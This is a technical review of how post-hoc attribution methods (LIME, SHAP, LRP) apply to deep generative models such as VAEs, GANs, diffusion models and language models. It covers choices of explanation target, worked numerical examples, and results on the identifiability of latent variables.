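# LIME, SHAP and LRP on Deep Generative Models: What Transfers and What Does Not

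## What post-hoc explanation assumes and what generative models lack

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. The most common kind is an attribution, a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to one number the model computed. The best-known attribution methods are LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All three date from 2015 to 2017 and were designed for predictive models, above all classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or the gene activity of a cell, and returns a score for each label in a set that people chose beforehand.

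A deep generative model is a neural network that learns to represent a data distribution and, usually, to draw new samples from it. *Enhancing scientific discoveries in molecular biology with deep generative models* (Lopez, Gayoso and Yosef, 2020) contrasts it with a classifier in terms of probability. A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative model also models the distribution of x itself, which is a harder statistical problem, and it can do so even when no y exists. For example, a classifier can identify a cell's type, while a generative model can learn which patterns of gene activity occur and generate data for plausible cells that nobody measured.

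### Four families of generative model

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), consists of two networks. The encoder maps a data point to a distribution over latent codes, a latent code being a vector of unlabelled variables from which the model generates a sample. The decoder maps a latent code back to a distribution over data. Training pushes up a lower bound on the log-probability of each data point:

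log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here z is the latent code, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The expectation term averages over codes drawn from q and rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term measures how far q(z | x) differs from the prior and penalises that difference. The model samples randomly twice, first when it draws a code and then when it draws data from the decoder's distribution. Generating a new sample requires only a draw from the prior and a pass through the decoder. Chen (2026) notes in *How Generative Models Generate* that the encoder is not used at this stage. scVI, one of the VAEs that Lopez and colleagues review, compresses a single cell's gene counts into a code of usually a few dozen variables, and its decoder returns a probability for each possible count of each gene.

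Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have no encoder. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the original design, in which a generator turns a vector of random noise into a complete sample, and a discriminator takes a real or generated sample and returns a single number, the probability that the sample came from the data. The two train against each other, and afterwards only the generator is needed to produce samples. The noise vector is the only source of randomness, so the same vector always gives the same image. A GAN also has no explicit formula for the distribution it has learned, so it does not directly give the probability of a particular photograph.

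A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Training adds a known amount of Gaussian noise to real data and teaches the network to predict that noise. A single call to the network takes a noisy image and a noise level and returns an estimate of the noise, so generating a finished image requires the whole chain of calls. The starting noise is random, and many samplers also add fresh noise at each step. Others solve a differential equation and, as Chen points out, follow a fixed path once the starting noise is chosen. A plain diffusion model learns no encoder, because a preset procedure adds noise to the data. Latent diffusion systems such as Stable Diffusion do have an encoder. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026) describes how they run diffusion in the latent space of a pre-trained autoencoder and feed in the text prompt through attention layers.

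Autoregressive language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They use the chain rule of probability, which writes the probability of a whole text as a product of terms p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text generated so far and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The next token is drawn at random from this distribution, and settings such as temperature control how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, notes that the GPT series has a "decoder-only" design without an encoder. "Decoder" has a different sense here, because such a model has no single latent code to decode. Nguyen (2026) stresses in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that each generated token is an output of the model and then becomes one of its inputs.

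### What the three methods take for granted

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) makes many altered copies of an input by removing words or masking image patches, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

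*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. A feature's score is the change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features could become known.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) introduced LRP, which passes a network's output backwards through its layers. Each neuron splits its share among the neurons that fed it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

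LIME, SHAP and LRP all assume that the output is worth explaining, that people can read the inputs, that an input can be removed in a sensible way, and that the model gives the same output each time it runs on the same input.

Post-hoc explanation first assumes that the model's output has a known meaning, because the meaning of the explanation depends on it. For LIME, the output is the probability of a class, and Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately when there are several. Bach and colleagues set up LRP so that a positive output signals the presence of what the classifier learned to detect and zero signals maximal uncertainty, which lets them read a pixel's score as evidence for or against that presence. In a classifier, the labels give the output its meaning. A generator returns a whole sample. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, and hardly anyone wants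 an explanation of one of them. A latent coordinate is a single number, but nobody has defined what it measures. The score from a GAN's discriminator has a plain meaning, but Goodfellow and colleagues proved that under ideal training it settles at one half for every input, leaving no differences in the score to attribute.

Post-hoc explanation probably doesn't require labeled training data. Researchers have extended LRP to anomaly detectors and to k-means clustering, according to *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025), and k-means learns without labels. These models still output a decision, such as which cluster a point belongs to.

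Even a classifier's inputs may need converting into a form people can understand. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the features a model uses from an "interpretable representation", which records whether each word or patch of similar pixels is present. They note that this representation fails for a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", because no list of patches can explain that label. VAE encoders, GAN discriminators and language models take the same kinds of input as classifiers, such as images or text. A VAE decoder takes a latent code, and a GAN generator or a diffusion model takes noise. The coordinates of these codes and noise inputs have no names, and even the choice of axes may be arbitrary.

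Most networks cannot accept an input with a feature missing, so removing a feature means replacing it with a substitute, called the baseline. LIME replaces an image patch with grey. SHAP in principle averages over the values the missing features might have taken given the known ones, though Lundberg and Lee treat features as independent to make the calculation practical. They also interpret LRP as using a reference value of zero throughout the network. SHAP's uniqueness theorem does not determine which baseline to use, because it holds only once someone has chosen how to score a partial set of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes that choice as left open and consequential.

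These conventions fit generative models poorly. In single-cell data a zero is a measurement, so setting a gene's count to zero represents the gene as silent rather than missing. In a latent code with a standard Gaussian prior, zero is both the mean and the most probable value of each variable. Setting a latent variable to zero therefore moves it to a more typical value, and the decoder still returns a complete sample.

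Repeatability matters most clearly for LIME, which compares the scores of altered copies of an input and needs the differences to come from the alterations. LIME is itself random, and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists inconsistency between runs among LIME's weaknesses. Randomness in the model makes this worse, and *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) names random latent variables as one reason generative models are hard to explain. However, repeatability is the easiest of the four assumptions to restore. An analyst can fix the noise, use the mean of the encoder's distribution instead of a sample from it, or explain token probabilities instead of sampled text. With the noise fixed, the explanation covers only one draw and may not hold for the next. *Who is Responsible?* (2025) includes stability across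 sampling settings among the properties a useful explanation should have.

| Model | Output with a clear meaning | Readable inputs | Sensible removal | Repeatable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes, a class score | Usually, as words or patches | By convention | Yes |
| VAE | Encoder: one number per latent variable, unlabelled. Decoder: no | Encoder: yes. Decoder: no | Encoder: by convention. Decoder: no | Yes for the encoder's mean; no for draws |
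| GAN | Discriminator: yes. Generator: no | Discriminator: yes. Generator: no | Discriminator: by convention. Generator: no | Yes, for a fixed noise vector |
| Diffusion model | No | Prompt: yes. Noise: no | Prompt: by deleting words. Noise: no | Only with all the noise fixed |
| Autoregressive language model | Next token: yes. Whole text: less clear | Yes, as tokens | By deleting or masking tokens | Yes for probabilities; no for sampled text |

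Which assumptions fail depends as much on the part of the model being explained as on the model family. An encoder, a discriminator or a single next-token prediction is similar enough to a classifier that LIME, SHAP and LRP need only modest changes. Decoders and generators lack nearly everything these methods assume.

### Where the question came from

Treppner, Binder and Hess (2022), in *Interpretable generative deep learning*, reviewed generative models for gene expression data. They briefly suggested that LIME, SHAP and LRP, which had succeeded on supervised networks, "might generally be applied to DGMs" (deep generative models). They reasoned that a DGM can easily produce the new, perturbed observations that many post-hoc methods need, and that the analyst can control the perturbations well because the model represents the joint distribution of latent and observed variables. These advantages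 are useful for LIME and SHAP, which work by altering inputs, but of little use for LRP, which makes a single backward pass and perturbs nothing.

The suggestion also leaves open what the methods would explain. Treppner and colleagues say that an unsupervised model's predictions are an observation's coordinates in the latent space. Explaining those predictions means explaining the encoder, which maps genes to coordinates. But they conclude that a local explanation should show how the observed variables respond when a latent variable changes, which means explaining the decoder. A VAE allows both kinds of explanation, but a GAN has no encoder and allows only the second, applied to its generator. Their review covered VAEs, GANs and deep Boltzmann machines (an older design made up entirely of random variables), so extending the proposal to diffusion and language models goes beyond the case they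 made.

Treppner and colleagues wrote that "a framework for rigorous evaluation of the explanatory performance" was missing. They proposed generating data from the extracted knowledge and testing models on it. They also saw a chance for biologists to check findings by experiment, though very few studies had done so. Three years later, *PXGen* (Huang, Weng and Yang, 2025) still described post-hoc work on generative models as very limited, and hard to evaluate where no benchmark exists. Its method sorts example inputs by how ordinary their latent codes look and how well the model reconstructs them, rather than scoring features. With a VAE trained only on handwritten zeros, it picked out other digits whose codes looked ordinary but which the decoder redrew as something like a zero. This is useful information about the model, but it doesn't identify which pixels were responsible.

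### Explaining a generative model and explaining with one

A separate line of research uses generative models to explain classifiers, and it is easy to mistake for an answer to the question Treppner and colleagues raised. In their review, they suggest that LIME might apply to generative models, then immediately cite a report that VAEs improve LIME. In that report, the VAE helps produce the explanation but is not the model being explained.

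In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examined a group of attribution methods that build on Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from a baseline image to the real one and adds up the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. The usual baseline is a black image, so dark pixels get no credit even when they matter. Recent variants use a VAE, a diffusion model or a related flow model to supply a more natural path, often starting from noise that they recover by running the generator backwards from the image.

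Kavak and Wachinger tested the parts of these pipelines separately on three image datasets and two classifier architectures. Straightening the generated paths between the same endpoints left the attributions as good or better. Shuffling the recovered noise among images, so that no image kept its own, improved the results of deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked pixels and measure the change in the class score. Plain Gaussian noise, with no generator, matched or beat both generators they tried. Averaging over several such noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

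This is good evidence against one use of generative models, and a reason for some caution about Treppner and colleagues' hope that realistic perturbations will prove useful. But it concerns paths for Integrated Gradients on image classifiers, so it does not refute that hope or settle whether anyone can explain a VAE or a diffusion model.

An analyst can also explain a generative model using perturbations that the same model produced. Any gap in what the model learned then affects the explanation too. If a VAE has failed to learn a rare type of cell, its perturbed cells will not include that type, and an attribution computed from them will not show that the type is missing.

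## Choosing the number to explain

Every attribution divides one number, the target, among the inputs. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls the rule that computes this number the "explanation target function". The methods need the rule as well as the number, because LIME and SHAP recompute the target for altered copies of the input, and LRP works backwards through the network that computes it. The usual target for a classifier is the score of the predicted class, but a generative model has at least six possible targets.

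In the table below, x is the input to explain and x′ is any altered copy of it. The encoder is f, and for a VAE, f(x′) is the mean of the encoder's distribution over codes. The decoder's reconstruction from f(x′) is r(x′). In the last two rows, x is a prompt, y is the ℓ-token text the model originally generated, y′ is the text it generates from x′, and s is a measure of similarity.

| Target | Formula | Question it answers | What it explains |
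|---|---|---|---|
| One latent coordinate | fⱼ(x′) | Which features raise or lower latent variable j? | Encoder |
| Whole representation | ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ | Which features put the input where it is in the latent space? | Encoder |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x′ − r(x′)‖² | Which features make the input hard to reconstruct? | Encoder and decoder together |
| Log-likelihood, or its lower bound | log p(x′) ≥ E[log p(x′ ∣ z)] − KL(q(z ∣ x′) ‖ p(z)) | Which features make the input probable or improbable under the model? | Decoder and prior; for the bound, also the encoder |
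| Mean log-probability of a generated text | (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ ∣ y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x′) | Which parts of the prompt made this text probable? | The language model's token probabilities |
| Similarity of a new output to the original | s(y′, y) | Which parts of the prompt change the output when they change? | The model, its sampling procedure and the similarity measure |

### Explaining an encoder explains inference

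All three methods can run on a latent coordinate much as they would on a class score, but the result is hard to interpret. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) computed a pixel map for each latent variable of VAEs designed for disentanglement, which aims to make each variable track one factor of variation. They trained 120 VAEs on each of two image datasets and, for each dataset, picked the one whose maps overlapped least. Even in these VAEs, a variable could respond to one handwritten digit but not to a similar one, or respond to the inside of a square in one image and to its edges in a similar image.

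Training for stronger disentanglement did not reliably separate the maps. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the maps overlapped more as the pressure towards disentanglement increased (a rank correlation of 0.43). Crabbé and van der Schaar argue convincingly that this happens because a shape's position and size are both visible at its edges. A map that highlights the edges therefore cannot show which of the two a variable tracks.

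Even a readable map of this kind would cover only half of the model. An encoder infers the latent code that fits existing data and plays no part in generation. Suppose two genes, A and B, always rise and fall together. An encoder can infer a cell's state from gene A alone, in which case an attribution of its output will correctly give gene B a score of zero. The decoder still has to compute a value for gene B from the latent code in every cell it generates, and the encoder's scores don't show how it does so.

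People who want samples keep only the decoder, but much of the work on explaining representations comes from people who have no use for it. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that after training an autoencoder on a task such as removing noise, practitioners typically keep only the encoder.

### The label-free target

If no single coordinate has a meaning, an analyst can try to explain all of them at once. Crabbé and van der Schaar start from a weighted sum. Let aᵢ(g, x) be the score that an attribution method gives to feature i when the target is g. They compute this score for every latent coordinate and weight each one by the coordinate's own value at x:

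bᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · aᵢ(fⱼ, x)

Computed this way, the explanation takes one run per coordinate, which is 512 runs for the largest encoder in their experiments. Linearity removes this cost. An attribution method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of targets equal the same weighted sum of its scores for each target. The weights fⱼ(x) are constants, because x stays fixed while x′ varies, so they can move inside the target:

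bᵢ = aᵢ(g, x), where g(x′) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) fⱼ(x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩

A single run on the inner product g therefore gives the same scores as the whole set of runs. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this label-free feature importance. Implementing it requires only a small wrapper around the encoder.

The target also inherits completeness. If a method's scores add up to the target minus a baseline value, then here they add up to g(x) − b₀. Since g(x) is the inner product of f(x) with itself,

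Σᵢ bᵢ = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀

For Integrated Gradients, b₀ is g evaluated at the baseline input. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, are both linear and complete, while a plain gradient map is linear but not complete. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that an earlier guarantee of this kind for LRP holds only in networks whose bias terms are all zero.

A small encoder shows the arithmetic. Let f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), with input (2, 1) and a baseline of zero. The representation is (3, 1), so the target is

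g(x′) = 3(x₁′ + x₂′) + 1(x₁′ − x₂′) = 4x₁′ + 2x₂′

The scores are 4 × 2 = 8 for the first input and 2 × 1 = 2 for the second. They sum to 10, which is 3² + 1², the squared norm of the representation. Scoring each coordinate separately and then combining the results gives the same answer. The first coordinate's scores are (2, 1) and the second's are (2, −1), and three times the first pair plus the second pair is (8, 2). The baseline matters as much as it does for a classifier. With a baseline of (1, 1) instead of zero, the scores become 4 and 0. Rotating the latent axes would not change the scores, but stretching one of them would.

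Completeness guarantees that the scores account for the whole target, but not that the target is worth explaining. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify their weights by observing that an inactive neuron outputs zero in many networks, so it should contribute nothing. This doesn't apply to a VAE, where zero is usually a latent variable's average value. If one variable tracked brightness, its value would be near zero for an image of average brightness, and the pixels that establish that brightness would get almost no credit. The squared norm of a VAE's code also measures how far the code lies from the centre of the prior, so the scores measure how much each feature contributes to making the code unusual. An analyst may well want to know that, but it is a narrower question than which features matter to the representation.

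Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the inner product on ordinary autoencoders, a classifier and SimCLR, a network that learns representations by matching altered versions of the same image. On VAEs, they used single coordinates instead of the inner product. In their deletion tests, removing the pixels with the highest label-free scores moved the representation much further than removing random pixels.

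Crabbé and van der Schaar also used the target to compare encoders. They trained four networks on the same handwritten digits, each for a different task: reconstructing the image, removing noise, filling in missing pixels, or classifying the digit. Each encoder compressed an image into four numbers. They then computed label-free Gradient SHAP maps for the same test images and correlated the maps between encoders, averaging over five runs.

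| | Reconstruction | Noise removal | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal | 0.39 | | |
| Filling in | 0.31 | 0.32 | |
| Classification | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

They conclude that the tasks produce representations that are not interchangeable, and that learning from labels changes the maps no more than switching from one unlabelled task to another. The second conclusion follows fairly directly from the table, where the highest correlation is between the classifier and the reconstruction encoder. The first requires a comparison they do not report, between two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting weights. If those also correlated at about 0.4, the differences in the table would be little evidence that the tasks produce different representations.

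### Similarity to what?

The inner product grows both when a representation points in a direction closer to the original's and when it gets longer. RELAX, another method that Lin and colleagues discuss, instead uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. This can make gradient-based methods fail. An input's cosine similarity to itself is 1, the highest possible value, so the gradient at that point is zero. In the two-input example, every point on the line from the zero baseline to (2, 1) has a representation pointing the same way as (3, 1), so Integrated Gradients would give both inputs a score of zero. Removing inputs still works, because the similarity falls to 0.45 without the first input and to 0.89 without the second.

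LRP has a related problem with cosine similarity. Lengthening a representation does not change its cosine similarity to anything, so contributions computed as gradient times value sum to zero across its coordinates. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applies LRP to the cosine similarity between two views of an image and avoids this by treating the norm as a constant. Doing the same in the example divides the inner product by 10, and the scores become 0.8 and 0.2.

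Lin and colleagues have a more basic objection to both targets. Similarity to the input's own representation may mean nothing to a person, since a feature can raise it by moving the representation away from meaningless noise. They replace the input with a corpus, a set of examples that the analyst chooses, and subtract similarity to a second set, the foil:

g(x′) = average cosine similarity of f(x′) to the corpus − average cosine similarity of f(x′) to the foil

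A biologist could use known T cells as the corpus and a random sample of other cells as the foil. The scores would then show which genes make a cell's representation resemble those of T cells more than those of the other cells. The examples take the place of a classifier's label. Lin and colleagues found that even one corpus example could work well and that results changed little beyond 20.

They tested the targets by adding the highest-ranked pixels first and tracking the probability that a classifier gave to the corpus's class, so higher scores are better. With Integrated Gradients on bone X-rays, their corpus-based target scored 0.807, against 0.631 for similarity to the input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it scored slightly lower than similarity to the input, at 0.386 against 0.403. The test somewhat favours the corpus-based target, because only that target uses examples of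 the class whose probability is measured.

### From a cell's embedding to a gene score

Genentech's *SIGnature*, a software package by Gold, Reyes and colleagues, applies attribution to the embeddings of models trained on single-cell data. Biologists can use it to search large collections of cells for those in which a given set of genes matters to the model. The researchers' main finding, reported in a 2025 preprint, is that the attributions reveal an inflammatory programme shared across diseases.

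Genentech's SIGnature package reduces an embedding to a number much as the label-free method does. *SIGnature.models.scimilarity*, the manual page for the SCimilarity encoder, describes a wrapper that multiplies the encoder's output by a stored copy of its output for the same cell. Summing those products gives ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩, though the manual does not mention the sum. The package then rescales each cell's scores, by default so that they sum to 1,000. This makes cells easier to compare but discards the total that completeness guarantees, which differs from cell to cell.

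Genentech's *Tutorial 2* runs the package on four families of model, including scVI, and averages the scores over a set of about 100 genes called MS1. Genentech's *Tutorial 3* checks the method on two artificial conditions. Cells built to resemble MS1 cells scored high on the gene set, and cells built from random counts scored very low. This result is reassuring about the software but is weak evidence for the explanation, because the package by default multiplies each attribution by the gene's measured activity, and MS1-like cells presumably already have high activity in MS1 genes. Averaging the activity of those genes might separate the two conditions just as well.

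Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, cite Gold and colleagues' work as an example of explaining representations. They argue for a different target because a representation can contain biological information that a later prediction never uses. They freeze the model, train a linear classifier on its representations and use LRP to explain that classifier's score for a cell type. They also compare LRP with plain gene activity, and LRP ranked known marker genes far higher. This approach needs labels again, and it explains what the model's representation contributes to one labelled task. The generative part of the model, if it has one, again plays no role.

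### Targets that include the decoder

Reconstruction error depends on the decoder as well as the encoder. It is a common number to explain in anomaly detection, because an autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to reconstruct abnormal data badly. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) is an early example. In *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model for computer network anomaly* (2021), the error was 0.01 for a normal record of network traffic and 0.731 for an attack, with a base value of 0.025. By completeness, the attack's SHAP scores must sum to the difference between its error and the base value, 0.706, so each score is one feature's contribution to that difference.

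The error is already a sum over features, but reading off the features with the largest errors instead of using an attribution method can mislead. The model reconstructs every feature from a code that depends on all of them, so one faulty value can spoil the reconstruction of another feature. Takeishi (2019) shows this in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, using principal component analysis, which acts as a linear encoder and decoder, on 11 measurements of cars. In each of 957 trials, he replaced one measurement of one car with the highest value in the test set. In one trial he altered the weight, but the largest error appeared in the engine size. Across the trials, SHAP-style scores identified the altered measurement more often than the raw errors did.

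An analyst using this target also has to decide what to compare the reconstruction with. In ‖x′ − r(x′)‖², the model receives the altered input x′, and its reconstruction is compared with that same altered input. Takeishi's scores take this form, which suits finding features that look abnormal. The analyst can instead compare the reconstruction with the original input x, using ‖x − r(x′)‖². This measures which features the model needs to rebuild x, so a normal feature can score highly.

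The log-likelihood is the most natural target for a model of a data distribution, though a VAE requires using the lower bound instead. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, the bound's first term is the negative average squared reconstruction error, multiplied by a constant. A linear attribution method can score this term and the KL term separately and add the results. The separate scores would show whether a feature makes an input improbable because the decoder cannot reproduce it or because it leads to an unusual code.

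The bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by KL(q(z | x′) ‖ p(z | x′)), the mismatch between the encoder's distribution over codes and the distribution of codes that fit x′ under the decoder. This mismatch changes with the input. Removing a feature may therefore lower the bound because the altered input is less probable, or only because the encoder handles unfamiliar inputs poorly, and the scores do not show which. Reconstruction error has the same weakness. Both targets also start from an existing data point, so although they involve the decoder, they explain how well the model accounts for that point, not how a latent code becomes a sample.

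### Targets for generated text

An autoregressive language model has no such gap, because it gives the exact probability of any text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, hold the original output fixed, alter the prompt and average the log-probabilities of the output's tokens. When the output is a single token, this average is the log-probability of a class, the usual target for a text classifier. Because SHAP is linear, adding the SHAP scores for each output token gives the scores for the sum of the log-probabilities.

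Holding the text fixed can understate the importance of part of the prompt. The model predicts each token from the altered prompt and all the original tokens before it, and those earlier tokens may be enough to predict the next one. Suppose the output is "New York" and deleting one word of the prompt lowers the log-probability of "New" by 4. After "New", "York" may be likely regardless of the prompt, so its log-probability barely changes and the average falls by only about 2. In a long answer whose first few words determine the rest, the part of the prompt that determined those words can get a small score.

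Similarity targets avoid this by letting the model write a new answer to each altered prompt. They also work when a company gives access to a model's text but not its probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues try several measures, including the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings and a separate model's estimate of how likely the original answer is to imply the new one. Any differences that a measure misses will also be missing from the explanation. If an embedding hardly distinguishes "the drug worked" from "the drug did not work", a word in the prompt that reverses the conclusion will get a low score. An analyst who does not fix the random draws also needs to know how much answers to the same prompt vary before attributing a change to any word.

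## Why latent axes make faithfulness hard to define

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. This definition is reasonably clear for a classifier, because a class score has the same meaning in every model trained on the same labels. The meaning of a latent variable can differ between models, even when they generate the same data with the same probabilities. An explanation of a latent variable can therefore be correct for one model and wrong for another.

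### One distribution, many latent spaces

For any decoder g and any invertible map A from the latent space to itself, we can replace each code z with A(z) and the decoder with g(A⁻¹(·)), which undoes A before decoding. Every new code then decodes to the same output as the code it replaced. If the new model also draws its codes from the transformed distribution, it generates the same samples with the same probabilities, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. The same argument applies to a GAN, because its training objective depends on the generator only through its samples.

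The two-input encoder from the previous section, f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), has an exact decoder: x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2. Rotating the code 45 degrees counterclockwise and swapping its axes gives (√2·x₁, √2·x₂), and the matching decoder divides each variable by √2. At the input (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, the scores for the first latent variable change from (2, 1) to (2.83, 0), and those for the second change from (2, −1) to (0, 1.41). Each latent variable used to depend on both inputs and now depends on only one. The label-free scores stay at 8 and 2, because rotating and swapping axes preserve inner products. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that these scores stay the same under every orthogonal transformation, including rotations, reflections and swaps of axes.

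If we stretch the second rotated axis tenfold, so that the code is (√2·x₁, 10√2·x₂), and the decoder reverses the stretch, reconstruction is still perfect. But the label-free scores become 8 and 200, so x₂ now ranks above x₁.

A standard-normal prior rules out this stretch. If x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance one half, the original and rotated codes follow the prior exactly, while the stretched variable has a variance of 100 instead of 1. An ordinary autoencoder has no prior, so its reconstruction loss does not favour one scale over another.

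Some changes other than rotations also preserve the prior. Because the prior is the same in every direction, we can turn each circle around the origin by its own angle without changing the distribution. For example, we can take the rotated code and turn each point anticlockwise by nine degrees for every unit of its squared length. The twisted codes still follow the prior, and a decoder that untwists them gives the same samples as before. But the label-free SHAP scores move from 8 and 2 to about 6 and 4, so the invariance that Crabbé and van der Schaar proved does not cover every change that preserves the prior.

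The table gives SHAP scores for x₁ and x₂ in each version of the model.

| Latent code | First latent variable | Second latent variable | Label-free target | Fits a standard-normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 8, 2 | Yes |
| Rotated | 2.83, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 8, 2 | Yes |
| Twisted | −0.05, −1.36 | 2.09, 0.74 | 6.0, 4.0 | Yes |
| Stretched | 2.83, 0 | 0, 14.1 | 8, 200 | No |

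Some targets avoid the problem. Reconstruction error compares an input with its decoded copy, and log-likelihood depends only on the distribution over data, so neither changes when a change to the decoder offsets a change to the code.

### The impossibility theorem

Disentanglement would remove the ambiguity if it made each latent variable track one real factor of variation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without further assumptions. For any prior under which two or more latent variables are independent, infinitely many invertible maps leave the prior unchanged but make each new variable depend on all the old ones. So if a method finds a perfectly disentangled code for one model, another model with the same data distribution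 has latent variables that are completely entangled with that code. The method cannot distinguish the two models because it receives only the data.

The theorem also holds for priors without the Gaussian's rotational symmetry, such as a uniform prior on a square. A suitable map converts each uniform variable to a Gaussian one by matching percentiles, rotates the pair, and converts back. The result is again uniform on the square, and each new variable depends on both old ones.

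Locatello and colleagues note that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. They ask researchers to state their assumptions, and their experiments suggest that the methods of the time lacked dependable assumptions. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels. An analyst who explains "latent variable 3" of a VAE may therefore be describing something that would disappear if the model were retrained with another seed.

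### Assumptions that fix the axes

Identifiability results give the conditions under which the data and the training objective determine the latent variables, usually up to their order and a rescaling of each one. Some of these results use an additional observed variable for each data point, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews two of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues (2019) showed that such a variable can identify the latent variables if they are independent given its value and it changes their distributions enough. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) built this idea into a VAE whose prior depends on the additional variable and whose decoder maps different codes to different outputs.

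For example, suppose two laboratories processed a set of cells. In laboratory A both latent variables have variance 1, and in laboratory B they have variances 1 and 4. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees changes nothing in laboratory A, but in laboratory B it gives the two variables a correlation of magnitude 0.6. The model requires them to be independent within each laboratory, so it cannot use the rotated code. This approach requires a record of which laboratory each cell came from, and the laboratories must differ in a way that rules out such rotations.

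A VAE's encoder usually returns a separate mean and variance for each latent variable and treats their noise as independent, which is called a diagonal posterior. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) proved that with a standard-normal prior, rotating the latent space changes neither the likelihood nor the lower bound that VAEs maximise. They then showed that using a diagonal posterior breaks this symmetry, although nobody introduced it for that purpose.

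Their worked example is a linear decoder that turns two latent variables, a and b, into the outputs (4a + b, −3a + b, 5a − b). The encoder's noise has variances σₐ² and σ_b², and it adds an average squared error of

50σₐ² + 3σ_b²

to the reconstruction. The coefficients are 4² + 3² + 5² and 1² + 1² + 1². The KL term penalises small variances, so for a given penalty the product σₐσ_b is fixed. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. The VAE reaches it by encoding a precisely and b roughly. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder changes the error to 30.5σₐ² + 22.5σ_b², and the minimum rises to about 52.4. Without noise the two versions would reconstruct equally well. With noise, the VAE does better when a highly influential direction has an axis to itself.

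For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues show that the noise favors decoders in which small changes to different latent variables alter the sample in perpendicular directions. They assume that the encoder either encodes a variable precisely or leaves it unused, which they found to be true for most of training. When they restored the symmetry by giving the encoder a full covariance matrix, the disentanglement score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12. For a linear VAE with a diagonal posterior, the best decoder is unique up to the order and signs of the latent variables, according to *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024).

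This preference depends on some directions affecting the data more than others. In the two-input example, both directions have equal effects, so a diagonal posterior leaves the rotation undetermined. Even where it does determine the axes, it does so much as principal component analysis does, by how much the data vary along them, but a biologist may be interested in a factor that has little effect on total variation.

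In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) define a factor as something whose effect on the data is orthogonal to the effects of the other factors, whether or not the factors are statistically independent. They prove that the latent variables are then identifiable, up to order and a rescaling of each, as long as every combination of latent values can occur. This condition is needed because more than one set of latent variables can satisfy orthogonality. For example, Cartesian and polar coordinates both describe a ball's position on a field with perpendicular directions, but on a rectangular field only the Cartesian pair can take every combination of values. The proof also requires an invertible, very smooth decoder and a technical restriction on how the latent directions vary together.

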